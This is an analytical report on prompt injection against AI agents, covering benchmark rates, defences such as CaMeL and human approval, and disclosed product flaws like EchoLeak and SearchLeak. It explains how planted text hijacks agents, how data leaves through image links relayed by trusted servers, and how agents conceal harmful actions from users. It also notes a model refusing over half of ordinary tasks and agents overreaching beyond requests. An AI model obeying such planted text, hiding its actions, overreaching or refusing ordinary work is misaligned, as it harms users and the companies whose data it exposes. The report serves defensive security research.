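A later CAISI test was more favourable to a Chinese model. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), no public attack hijacked the model, which Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. CAISI used a private test called HijackEval, which imitates a workspace with email, calendar and documents. For each combination of model, attacker's task and place to hide the attack, the testers chose the best of 31 publicly available attacks on one set of cases and then measured its success on another.

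CAISI then let an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models, but for fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one attacker's task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' safeguards switched on but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, so some of the gap between them may come from those safeguards rather than the models themselves.

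### Theft through a web search tool

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested one kind of theft on more than two dozen models. The agent could fetch web pages and had access to a company's internal knowledge base, which contained a secret about a fictional "Project Alpha". The user asked for a summary of a blog post. Text in the post that a human reader couldn't see told the agent to look up the secret and request a web address containing it. The request delivered the secret to the researchers' server.

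These two tools are enough for the lethal trifecta, because the web tool both brings in the hostile text and carries the data out.

The team made 12 versions of each of 89 attack templates, including the unaltered one, and tried each of the resulting 1,068 attacks once on every model. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts, the largest Qwen3 model in 28.3%, and DeepSeek V3.1 in 1.9%. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never leaked it. A model's size, as roughly measured by its number of parameters, didn't predict the result.

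The researchers sent the agent straight to the hostile page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get that page into the search results. But a real attacker could try more than once, which the experiment left out. The agent had no protection beyond what was built into the model.

The zeros should be interpreted as cautiously as the 11% in CAISI's first test, because several of the most effective templates had been public since at least 2023 and none of the attacks targeted a particular model.

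### A public competition

Competitions can uncover new attacks because they give many people a reason to look for them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a three-week contest run by the security company Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

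Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with specialised tools, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The final rates cover 37 scenarios because the organisers left out four from a trial round. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with specialised tools, at 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for computer-use agents and 2.51% for coding agents.

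In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, unlike in the earlier tests, its final reply gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. In seven scenarios, only the program's check counted. Scoring the reply makes the test more realistic in one respect, because few users will read a long record of an agent's tool calls if the closing summary looks normal.

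Counting only attacks that the agent hid from the user also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, and multiplying the two gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid 23.7% of its harmful actions, so its 0.5% rate implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. For someone who mainly wants to know whether data could leave the company, the 16% and 2% figures are the relevant ones, because the data is lost even if the agent's reply reveals the theft.

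In other ways the contest made attacks easier. Attackers saw the whole conversation between user and agent before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger. They also saw which tools the agent had been using. An outsider who emails the office assistant normally knows none of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, meaning one request from the user and everything the agent does in response.

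Calling the published rates an upper bound is too strong, however, because they divide successes by all attempts, including abandoned drafts and attempts that may have worked but that nobody submitted. Participants could test an idea as often as they liked and submit only what they wanted judged. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. An attacker with one well-tested text would succeed more often than participants did on an average attempt.

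As in CAISI's repeated attempts, the weakness was uneven across scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, while the other 24 held against hundreds of attempts. If participants had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 80% of the scenarios instead of 35%.

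After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on the largest Qwen3 model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had worked on the Qwen3 model in the contest succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to develop the attack on the most resistant one.

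CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and was not consistently related to their capability. The contest has limits as a ranking because participants chose their own targets and a few skilled people found a large share of the attacks. Most models also ran with extended reasoning off, though many people use them with it on. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and all three companies had models in the contest. Models were given random names so that participants did not know which one they were attacking, which removes one possible source of bias.

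### Why the rates differ so much

An attack success rate has a numerator and a denominator, and these tests define both differently:

| Test | Attempts counted | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, January 2025 | Strongest new attack on one model | Agent completes the attacker's task | 81% |
| Rall and colleagues | 1,068 attacks based on general templates, one try each | Secret reaches the attacker's server | 0–72.4% |
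| Dziemian and colleagues, contest | Everything participants tried | Harmful action, usually with no sign of it in the reply | 0.5–8.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, rerun | Only attacks that had already worked on some model | Same as in the contest | 2.5–53% |

CAISI's 81% and the contest's 0.5% aren't directly comparable. The 81% is the success rate of the best attack that a team of experts found for one model, while the 0.5% is an average over thousands of tries by people of varying skill, with a stricter definition of success. The models probably improved between the two tests, but the size of the improvement can't be worked out from these figures. The last two rows of the table come from the same study and largely the same models, yet the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from 8.5% to 45% between them because the researchers had removed the attacks that never worked.

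Even the ranking of models can change from one test to another. Grok 4 was by far the easiest model to steal data from in the web search experiment, yet it was among the more resistant models in the contest. DeepSeek V3.1 did well in the web search experiment but was successfully attacked at least once in every contest scenario it entered. A company that chooses a model by its rank in one test may therefore get one that doesn't resist the attacks the company actually faces.

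With that caveat, the measured rates can replace the 2% guessed in the email example, which is close to the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in the contest. In the example, a hijacked agent wrote to 15 contacts, and suitable agents read 10% of those messages. The text would keep spreading if more than about 67% of those agents obeyed it. At the 53% measured in the rerun, each hijack would cause about 0.8 new ones, so the spread would die out. At 81%, each would cause about 1.2, and the spread would continue. A sustained worm in ordinary office mail would therefore need something like CAISI's best attack, used against many companies whose agents all share the same weakness. Plain phishing can succeed with a much weaker attack. At 53%, the attacker's original 1,000 emails would hijack 53 agents, which would send 795 phishing messages from real people's accounts.

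### The models of 2026

Some developers now publish hijacking rates in a model's system card, which describes the tests done before release. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the agent used a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

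The simple formula would turn 17.8% into 99% after 25 attempts. As in CAISI's test, some cases apparently resist the attack however often the attacker tries. The difference between the coding and graphical interface results is as striking as the effect of repetition, and a buyer who saw only the coding result would have thought the problem was solved.

Later Claude models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of test results for Claude models, has these attack success rates:

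| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser use, no safeguards | Browser use, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0.00% |

The computer-use figures are for extended thinking. The drop from 17.8% to 0.43% is about fortyfold, far too large to be due to chance. The 0.68% for Mythos Preview is one success in 148. If the test with safeguards was the same size, the zero in the last column is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

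The results for the next generation are harder to interpret. According to Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapted to the model succeeded in coding 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The earlier Opus 4.6 had scored 0% in coding. Either Opus 4.8 was less resistant to attack or it faced stronger attacks, and it's impossible to tell which from the percentages alone.

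Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, resists attacks on agents about as well as earlier models, and that it achieved the best result yet on an external prompt injection test by Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the company for quietly reporting, under a reassuring headline, that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection.

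Both descriptions can be correct. Anthropic places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its tests of coding and computer use. Since Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 in coding, it presumably did worse there than Mythos Preview, which had done very well. The Gray Swan result is useful because an outside company designed the test. But Gray Swan gives developers the contest attacks that worked on their own models, so a good score may partly reflect training on similar attacks.

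Anthropic has since released newer models, so the percentages above are for older versions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection among the subjects of the system card published in November.

In the rerun, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference probably overstates the improvement, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none written for Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were among the more resistant models in the contest, but newer versions are not necessarily safer. Simula found regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 comparable to those it criticised in Anthropic's.

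## Tests of defences: what lowers the risk and by how much

To reduce the risk from planted text, developers can train the model to resist it, filter what the agent reads, prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions, limit what the agent can reach, or ask a person to approve its actions.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions by showing it examples and rewarding it for keeping to the user's task. A filter is usually a second, smaller model that reads incoming text first and removes or flags anything that looks like an attack. A simpler method is to rearrange the input, such as by marking the untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. All of these work before the agent chooses an action, so they can stop data theft, phishing and malware. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out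 that such defences depend on what a model has learned and offer no hard guarantee.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero when their developers introduced them. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the 12 were mainly meant to stop users from jailbreaking a model. These are the results for the ten aimed at prompt injection:

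| Defence | How it works | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to show the model what to trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | all |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | over 90% |
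| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a test model from a dummy task | all |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

The tests differed from one defence to the next, so the table is not a ranking. The important contrast is with older results, in which AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Keeping a defence secret would not have helped much, since attacks written without knowledge of MELON still beat it 76% of the time.

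These attackers had a lot of computing power, and those attacking the filters could see the filter's score for each attempt. A stranger who emails the office assistant normally can't see those scores. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, such as someone who sends the same text to a thousand companies. But human skill can make up for a lack of computing power. In a competition the team ran with over 500 participants, the participants together beat every defence on a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

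### CaMeL: planning before reading

Designers can instead assume that hostile text will fool whichever model reads it, and give that model no access to the tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main design of this kind, Google DeepMind's CaMeL. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with a request that the office assistant might receive, to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

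1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so the worst a planted instruction can do is make it return the wrong address.
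4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an untrusted email, so it gets an untrusted tag too.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags. If the address is one the worker already trusts, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the worker or refuse.

The separation between the two models comes from Willison's own "Dual LLM" proposal of 2023. By itself, it stops planted text from adding a step to the plan, but if the worker asks the assistant to send Bob a document, an attacker can still replace Bob's address with their own and receive it. The policies and the tags, which are called capabilities, are meant to prevent this. Hardy's capabilities attached permission to a file, whereas CaMeL attaches it to each piece of data, so an assistant with access to the whole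 mailbox can still be barred from sending a particular email to a particular person.

CaMeL can counter data theft by checking both what data is leaving and who will receive it. It counters phishing by stopping a stranger's email from triggering a new message to everyone in the address book. But if the user asks the agent to summarise a web page and send the summary to a colleague, the summary may contain the attacker's link unless a policy also covers the body of the message. Malware can spread only if the agent runs or publishes code. The attacker can't add such a step to the plan, but the plan may already contain one if the user has asked the agent to install something.

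Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, worked out how much the planning step achieves alone. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking environment, the attack needed a tool or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning first should defeat about two-thirds of the attacks without any policy. However, when the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planning model once wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, and attacks got through. CaMeL's policies were off in that test; with them on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

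Garby and colleagues also built a similar agent, with mathematically proved rules for tracking data. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against it, both in the same case, where the user asked the agent to pay whatever a text file specified and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues say that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind. Tracking the sources of data cannot distinguish an honest bill from a false one if the user has told the agent to pay whatever the bill says.

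### What CaMeL costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in the original AgentDojo tests with "comparable task performance". Other researchers who have run CaMeL report a much larger loss of performance.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 under SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's software to run this comparison, so the 29 might be too low. But Garby and colleagues got a similar result in the banking environment, where CaMeL with its policies on completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of two models, about half as many as with the policies off. Much of the drop in completed tasks evidently comes from the policies, because some ordinary tasks require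 data flows that a strict policy forbids.

Planning before reading can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, because the planning model has to write a program to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a set of professional tasks that several agents share. It lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL also uses more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a version that operates a computer's screen, and 29.6 times for a related design that consults the planning model again at every step.

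CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, so a long task can fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before the agent starts work, so that the planning model can repair a bad plan.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents delegate to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to each of three agents and asked the first to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The first agent's planning model never received it, but its program pasted the summary into a request to the agent that sent messages. That agent's planning model treated the request as coming from its user and sent the data to an outsider as well as the colleague. The researchers' fix passes instructions and data between agents separately. On a version of AgentDojo with the tools divided among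 several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. The fix reduced completed work on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three more gaps. CaMeL treats the user's first request as safe, even if the user has pasted hostile text into it. It also does not prevent manipulated output, and it can leak information through side channels such as how long a program takes to run.

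### Limits on permissions and outbound channels

The simplest defence is to remove an ability the attack needs. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three things in any session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. Meta describes three ways its hypothetical Email-Bot could comply. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data (for instance in a test environment), or read everything but send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

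Reading only trusted senders' mail keeps out strangers, but not a message from a colleague whose own assistant an attacker has hijacked. The other limits stop different harms:

| Limit | Data theft | Phishing | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private data or sensitive systems | Blocks it | Little effect if the agent can still send mail | Little effect if the agent can still publish code |
| Mail only to trusted recipients | Closes email, but not web requests | Protects strangers, but not the worker's contacts | Little effect |
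| No web addresses that the agent has composed itself | Closes most web requests, but not email | Little effect | Little effect |
| Agent can propose code but not merge it | Little effect | Little effect | Keeps it out of the product, but not off the agent's own machine |

The limit on web addresses comes from Meta's example of a travel assistant, which may open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, so it can't hide a secret in an address it writes itself. For the coding agent that finds a planted instruction to install an unapproved component, OpenAI recommends that the repository's rules block the component and that someone else merge the code. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the change doesn't reach production. OpenAI also recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task, with a separate check at the system that holds the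 data.

An agent's permissions can change during a task. In one of Meta's examples, the agent starts with access to the internet but not to private data. When it opens internal systems, it loses its ability to communicate and can't switch back.

There is no attack success rate for the Rule of Two. The rule protects an agent by withholding a permission, so better-worded attacks don't weaken it. It fails if the developer overlooks an outbound channel or classes a sensitive system as harmless. Meta warns that the rule is no substitute for other security measures, and that a design can satisfy it and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. This is a serious weakness because many useful agents need all three abilities and so depend on human approval.

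### Approval by humans

Asking a person before every risky action could in principle stop all three harms, but in practice people approve nearly everything. Users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requested actions are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

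Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people tiring of reading prompts. An automatic check caught 89% of the same commands. Together, the testers and the check caught 943 commands, of which the check missed only six, so adding the testers' approval to the check would have made almost no difference.

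The testers were not working on their own code, and some might have been more careful if they had been. Anthropic was also about to make the automatic check its default and had an interest in the result. But other evidence suggests the problem is real. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script looks routine whatever the script contains. An attacker can also corrupt the agent's explanation. Choi and colleagues did this with a forged comment, which coding agents cited to justify a command.

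Standing rules, meant to cut down on prompts, blocked less agent overreach than per-action approval or automatic review in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on automatic review, and some first wrote rules with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". The people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the agent's requests.

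In Yan's study, having people approve each action worked at least as well as automatic review, contrary to Anthropic's result. The results probably differ because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Yan also tested an agent that overreached on its own, not one under attack, so the study shows how people handle prompts but not how many attacks they would stop.

Asking users for approval less often, and about more important decisions, looks more promising. A worker who sees two requests a day will probably read them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends confirming the goal before the agent starts, letting low-risk actions proceed, and forbidding some actions.

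### An automatic check in place of the person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two layers of Claude Code's automatic check. The first scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack. The second is a model that judges each risky action before it happens. This model is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text the agent has read or the agent's own explanations, so a hijacked agent can't argue for its actions. To succeed, an attack has to get past the scan, hijack the agent, and produce an action that looks like something the user wanted.

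In an early test, the second layer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from real work. The fast first of its two stages would alone have missed only 1.8% of the thefts but blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. Anthropic chose to let more thefts through so that people could get their work done. The layer also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far without any attacker, usually because the layer read too much into something the user had said.

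Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, ran the best test of the complete system against planted instructions. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automatic check on. In the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time, down from 19.03% with full access and no review.

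The Claude result is good, but it is weak evidence of how well the check works. Without any safeguards, attacks on the same three models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or in about two of 2,160 attempts, so the check had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Given what Nasr and colleagues found, attacks tuned against the newer models and the check itself would probably succeed more often. The OpenAI result is clearer evidence that an automatic check helps, since the check cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds, though OpenAI has since changed it.

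### Better models or guarantees

Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1%. On this view, only a design that makes certain actions impossible is good enough. Others expect better training to solve the problem. In November 2025, a security blog quoting Meta's Rule of Two guide complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed prompt injection could be fixed.

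Those people can point to the two strongest models Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. Without CaMeL, 1.5% and 0% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against them, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. If a model resists nearly every attack, a design that halves useful work is hard to justify. Criminals may also move on to easier targets long before the attack success rate reaches zero.

The companies are more cautious in their published guidance. Anthropic writes that its automatic check does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. OpenAI writes that "instructions alone are a weak defense". Meta's rule applies only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

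The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on the harm they can do. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails can expect to hijack one assistant. That matters little if the assistant can only draft replies, but it is unacceptable if the assistant can pay invoices or publish software that thousands of companies install. Willison is therefore right about irreversible actions, but a company can reasonably rely on a resistant model for summaries and drafts.

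Guarantees also have gaps. CaMeL protects only what someone has written a policy for, and Willison is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about security policies. Garby and colleagues found two ways a program could leak a secret past CaMeL's tracking. But engineers can find and permanently fix flaws of this kind, whereas retraining a model against one wording of an attack leaves it open to the next.

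Better models may also make strict designs more practical. CaMeL reduced task performance less for the strongest models than for the others, presumably because stronger models are better at writing a plan without seeing the data. If that continues, the choice between resistant models and designs with guarantees will matter less, because companies will be able to use both.

### What a defence test must report

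The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96% when the attacks changed, so a test of a defence needs attacks adapted to that defence. A test with a fixed list of known attacks can show that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong. Peters-Gill and colleagues make the same point about the 0% attack success rate for GPT-5.5.

Testers also have to repeat their attempts and report the number of separate scenarios. Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent evidence. If 4% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 72 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. A result of zero therefore doesn't rule out a weakness that a patient attacker could find.

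Success rates should be reported separately for each harm. Trajectory Labs' scenarios included data theft, financial fraud and phishing for passwords, but Anthropic breaks the success rates down only by whether the agent worked with text or with screenshots. A company with a coding agent would want to know whether an overall rate of 5% means that 5% of attempts succeed for every harm, or that 15% of attempts to run malware succeed and no others do.

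Finally, the test must report how much useful work the agent still does, because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Refusals can distort even a test of an undefended model. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks when no attack was present, perhaps because it recognised the setting as a security test. *AutoDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark for defences, reports the attack success rate and the share of tasks the agent completes in normal use and under attack.

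## Demonstrations on live products: data taken out

An imitation workplace lacks much of what surrounds the model in a commercial product, such as the vendor's filters, the software that displays the answers, and the rules about which servers it may contact. Security researchers attack the products themselves to find out whether an attack gets past all of these. They usually report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish a description, called a disclosure, once the vendor has fixed it. Many flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

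### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found it in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from public documents in *EchoLeak* but did not repeat it.

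The attacker is an outsider who can't log in to the company's Copilot but can email an employee. Copilot can read that employee's mail and any file the employee can open. The attacker's email contains only text, and Reddy and Gujral assume that ordinary mail security lets it through.

The attack takes effect only when the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot then searches the mailbox and files for relevant passages and puts them in the model's context. If the search also retrieves the attacker's email, its text ends up in the same context as confidential documents, and nothing stops it from influencing what the model does with them. Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation".

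Microsoft had several defenses in place. One was a classifier that scanned incoming text for planted instructions, but it missed the researchers' instructions because they had worded them like an ordinary request to the human recipient.

The attacker then needed a way to send the data out. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but it could write an answer that contained a link, and a link's address can contain data. Microsoft therefore filtered outside links out of Copilot's answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing a link, so the attacker's link stayed in. At this stage, the employee would still have had to click the link for the data to be stolen.

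An image removed the need for a click, because the program that displays the answer loads images automatically and sends out their addresses when it does. Microsoft had another barrier here, a content security policy, which lists the servers a page may load things from. The attacker's server was not on the list, but the list included a Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The employee's program contacted the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data.

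The planted text also told Copilot not to mention the email. The employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

Each barrier stopped a cruder version of the attack, but none was enough alone:

| Barrier | What it stopped | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for incoming text | Obvious commands to the assistant | It judged the wording, which the attacker can change |
| Filter for links in answers | Links written in the usual way | Another valid way of writing them got through |
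| List of permitted image sources | Images from the attacker's own server | It checked the first server contacted, not where that server passed the request on, and it had no effect on links that the employee clicked |

In a "zero-click" attack, the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email. The data that leaked also depended on what else Copilot had retrieved, so an attacker could not count on getting a particular document.

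Microsoft had begun repairs by April 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. The flaw became public on June 11. Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The company was well placed to check, since stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. But it also had an interest in finding no exploitation, and Reddy and Gujral do not report which records it searched.

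The EchoLeak paper overstates a few things. It calls EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data out of a production system, but Willison's list of affected products goes back to April 2023. It also says that the ticks in its table of defences mean full coverage "in our tests", but its limitations section says that there were no experiments, so the table is better read as reasoning about the design.

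One recommendation is that Copilot never use mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal matters. This would have stopped EchoLeak whatever the email's wording, because the hostile text would not have reached the confidential files. But Copilot would also miss relevant mail from new customers and suppliers. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft has since added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some situations.

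### Other ways in and out

Researchers disclosed many similar flaws in 2026. Four of them differ from EchoLeak in how the attacker's text gets in, how the data gets out, or both:

| Flaw and date of disclosure | Entry point | Data in reach | Outbound channel | What the victim does | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Email | User's mail and files | Image, relayed by Teams | Asks Copilot a question | Repaired on its servers |
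| ShareLeak, Microsoft Copilot Studio, April 2026 | Form on a SharePoint site | Customer records in connected lists | Email | Nothing | Repaired on its servers |
| PipeLeak, Salesforce Agentforce, April 2026 | Public sales enquiry form | Customer records, in bulk | Email | Asks the agent to review the enquiry | Called the leak "configuration-specific" |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2026 | Link to a Microsoft site | User's mail, calendar and files | Image, relayed by Bing | Clicks the link | Repaired and rated critical |
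| Claude's web-fetching tool, July 2026 | Web page | Memories of earlier chats | Series of web requests | Has Claude open the page | Repaired, but paid no reward |

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a way to give Copilot instructions through a link, without a hostile email or document. The address of Copilot's search page can include a search query, which Copilot treated as a request from the user, so an attacker only had to get an employee to click a prepared link. A defence that separates the user's request from untrusted content, such as CaMeL, would not have helped, because the attacker's text arrived as the user's request. The link also led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to block it.

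To block images in Copilot's answers, Microsoft converted any page code into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it had already requested the image by the time the code was converted. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted sources, and Bing's image search then contacted the attacker's address from Bing's own servers. According to Varonis, the attack needed all three flaws.

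Varonis's worked example extracts the subject line of one email. That can be enough to steal a login code, since many services put the code there. The company also lists salaries and acquisition plans among the data at risk. This is a reasonable inference from Copilot's permissions, but the example does not demonstrate it.

ShareLeak and PipeLeak were simpler because the agents they targeted were allowed to send email, so the attacker needed no relay or hidden image. Capsule Security found both, and CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) summarises its findings. ShareLeak targeted Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, and PipeLeak targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's product for agents that work with customer records. In each case the attacker typed instructions into a form, and the agent that processed the form looked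 up other customers' records and emailed them out. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged suspicious behaviour in ShareLeak, but the agent still sent the data.

EchoLeak needed a complicated route to get data out because Copilot could only answer questions. As vendors give their assistants more tools, attackers will need fewer such workarounds, and restrictions on images and links will provide less protection.

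Agentforce had a similar flaw, ForcedLeak, earlier, in September 2025. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* describes how the hostile text also came in through a sales enquiry form, but the data left through an image. Salesforce responded by preventing the agent from producing links to untrusted sites, but PipeLeak used a different outbound channel.

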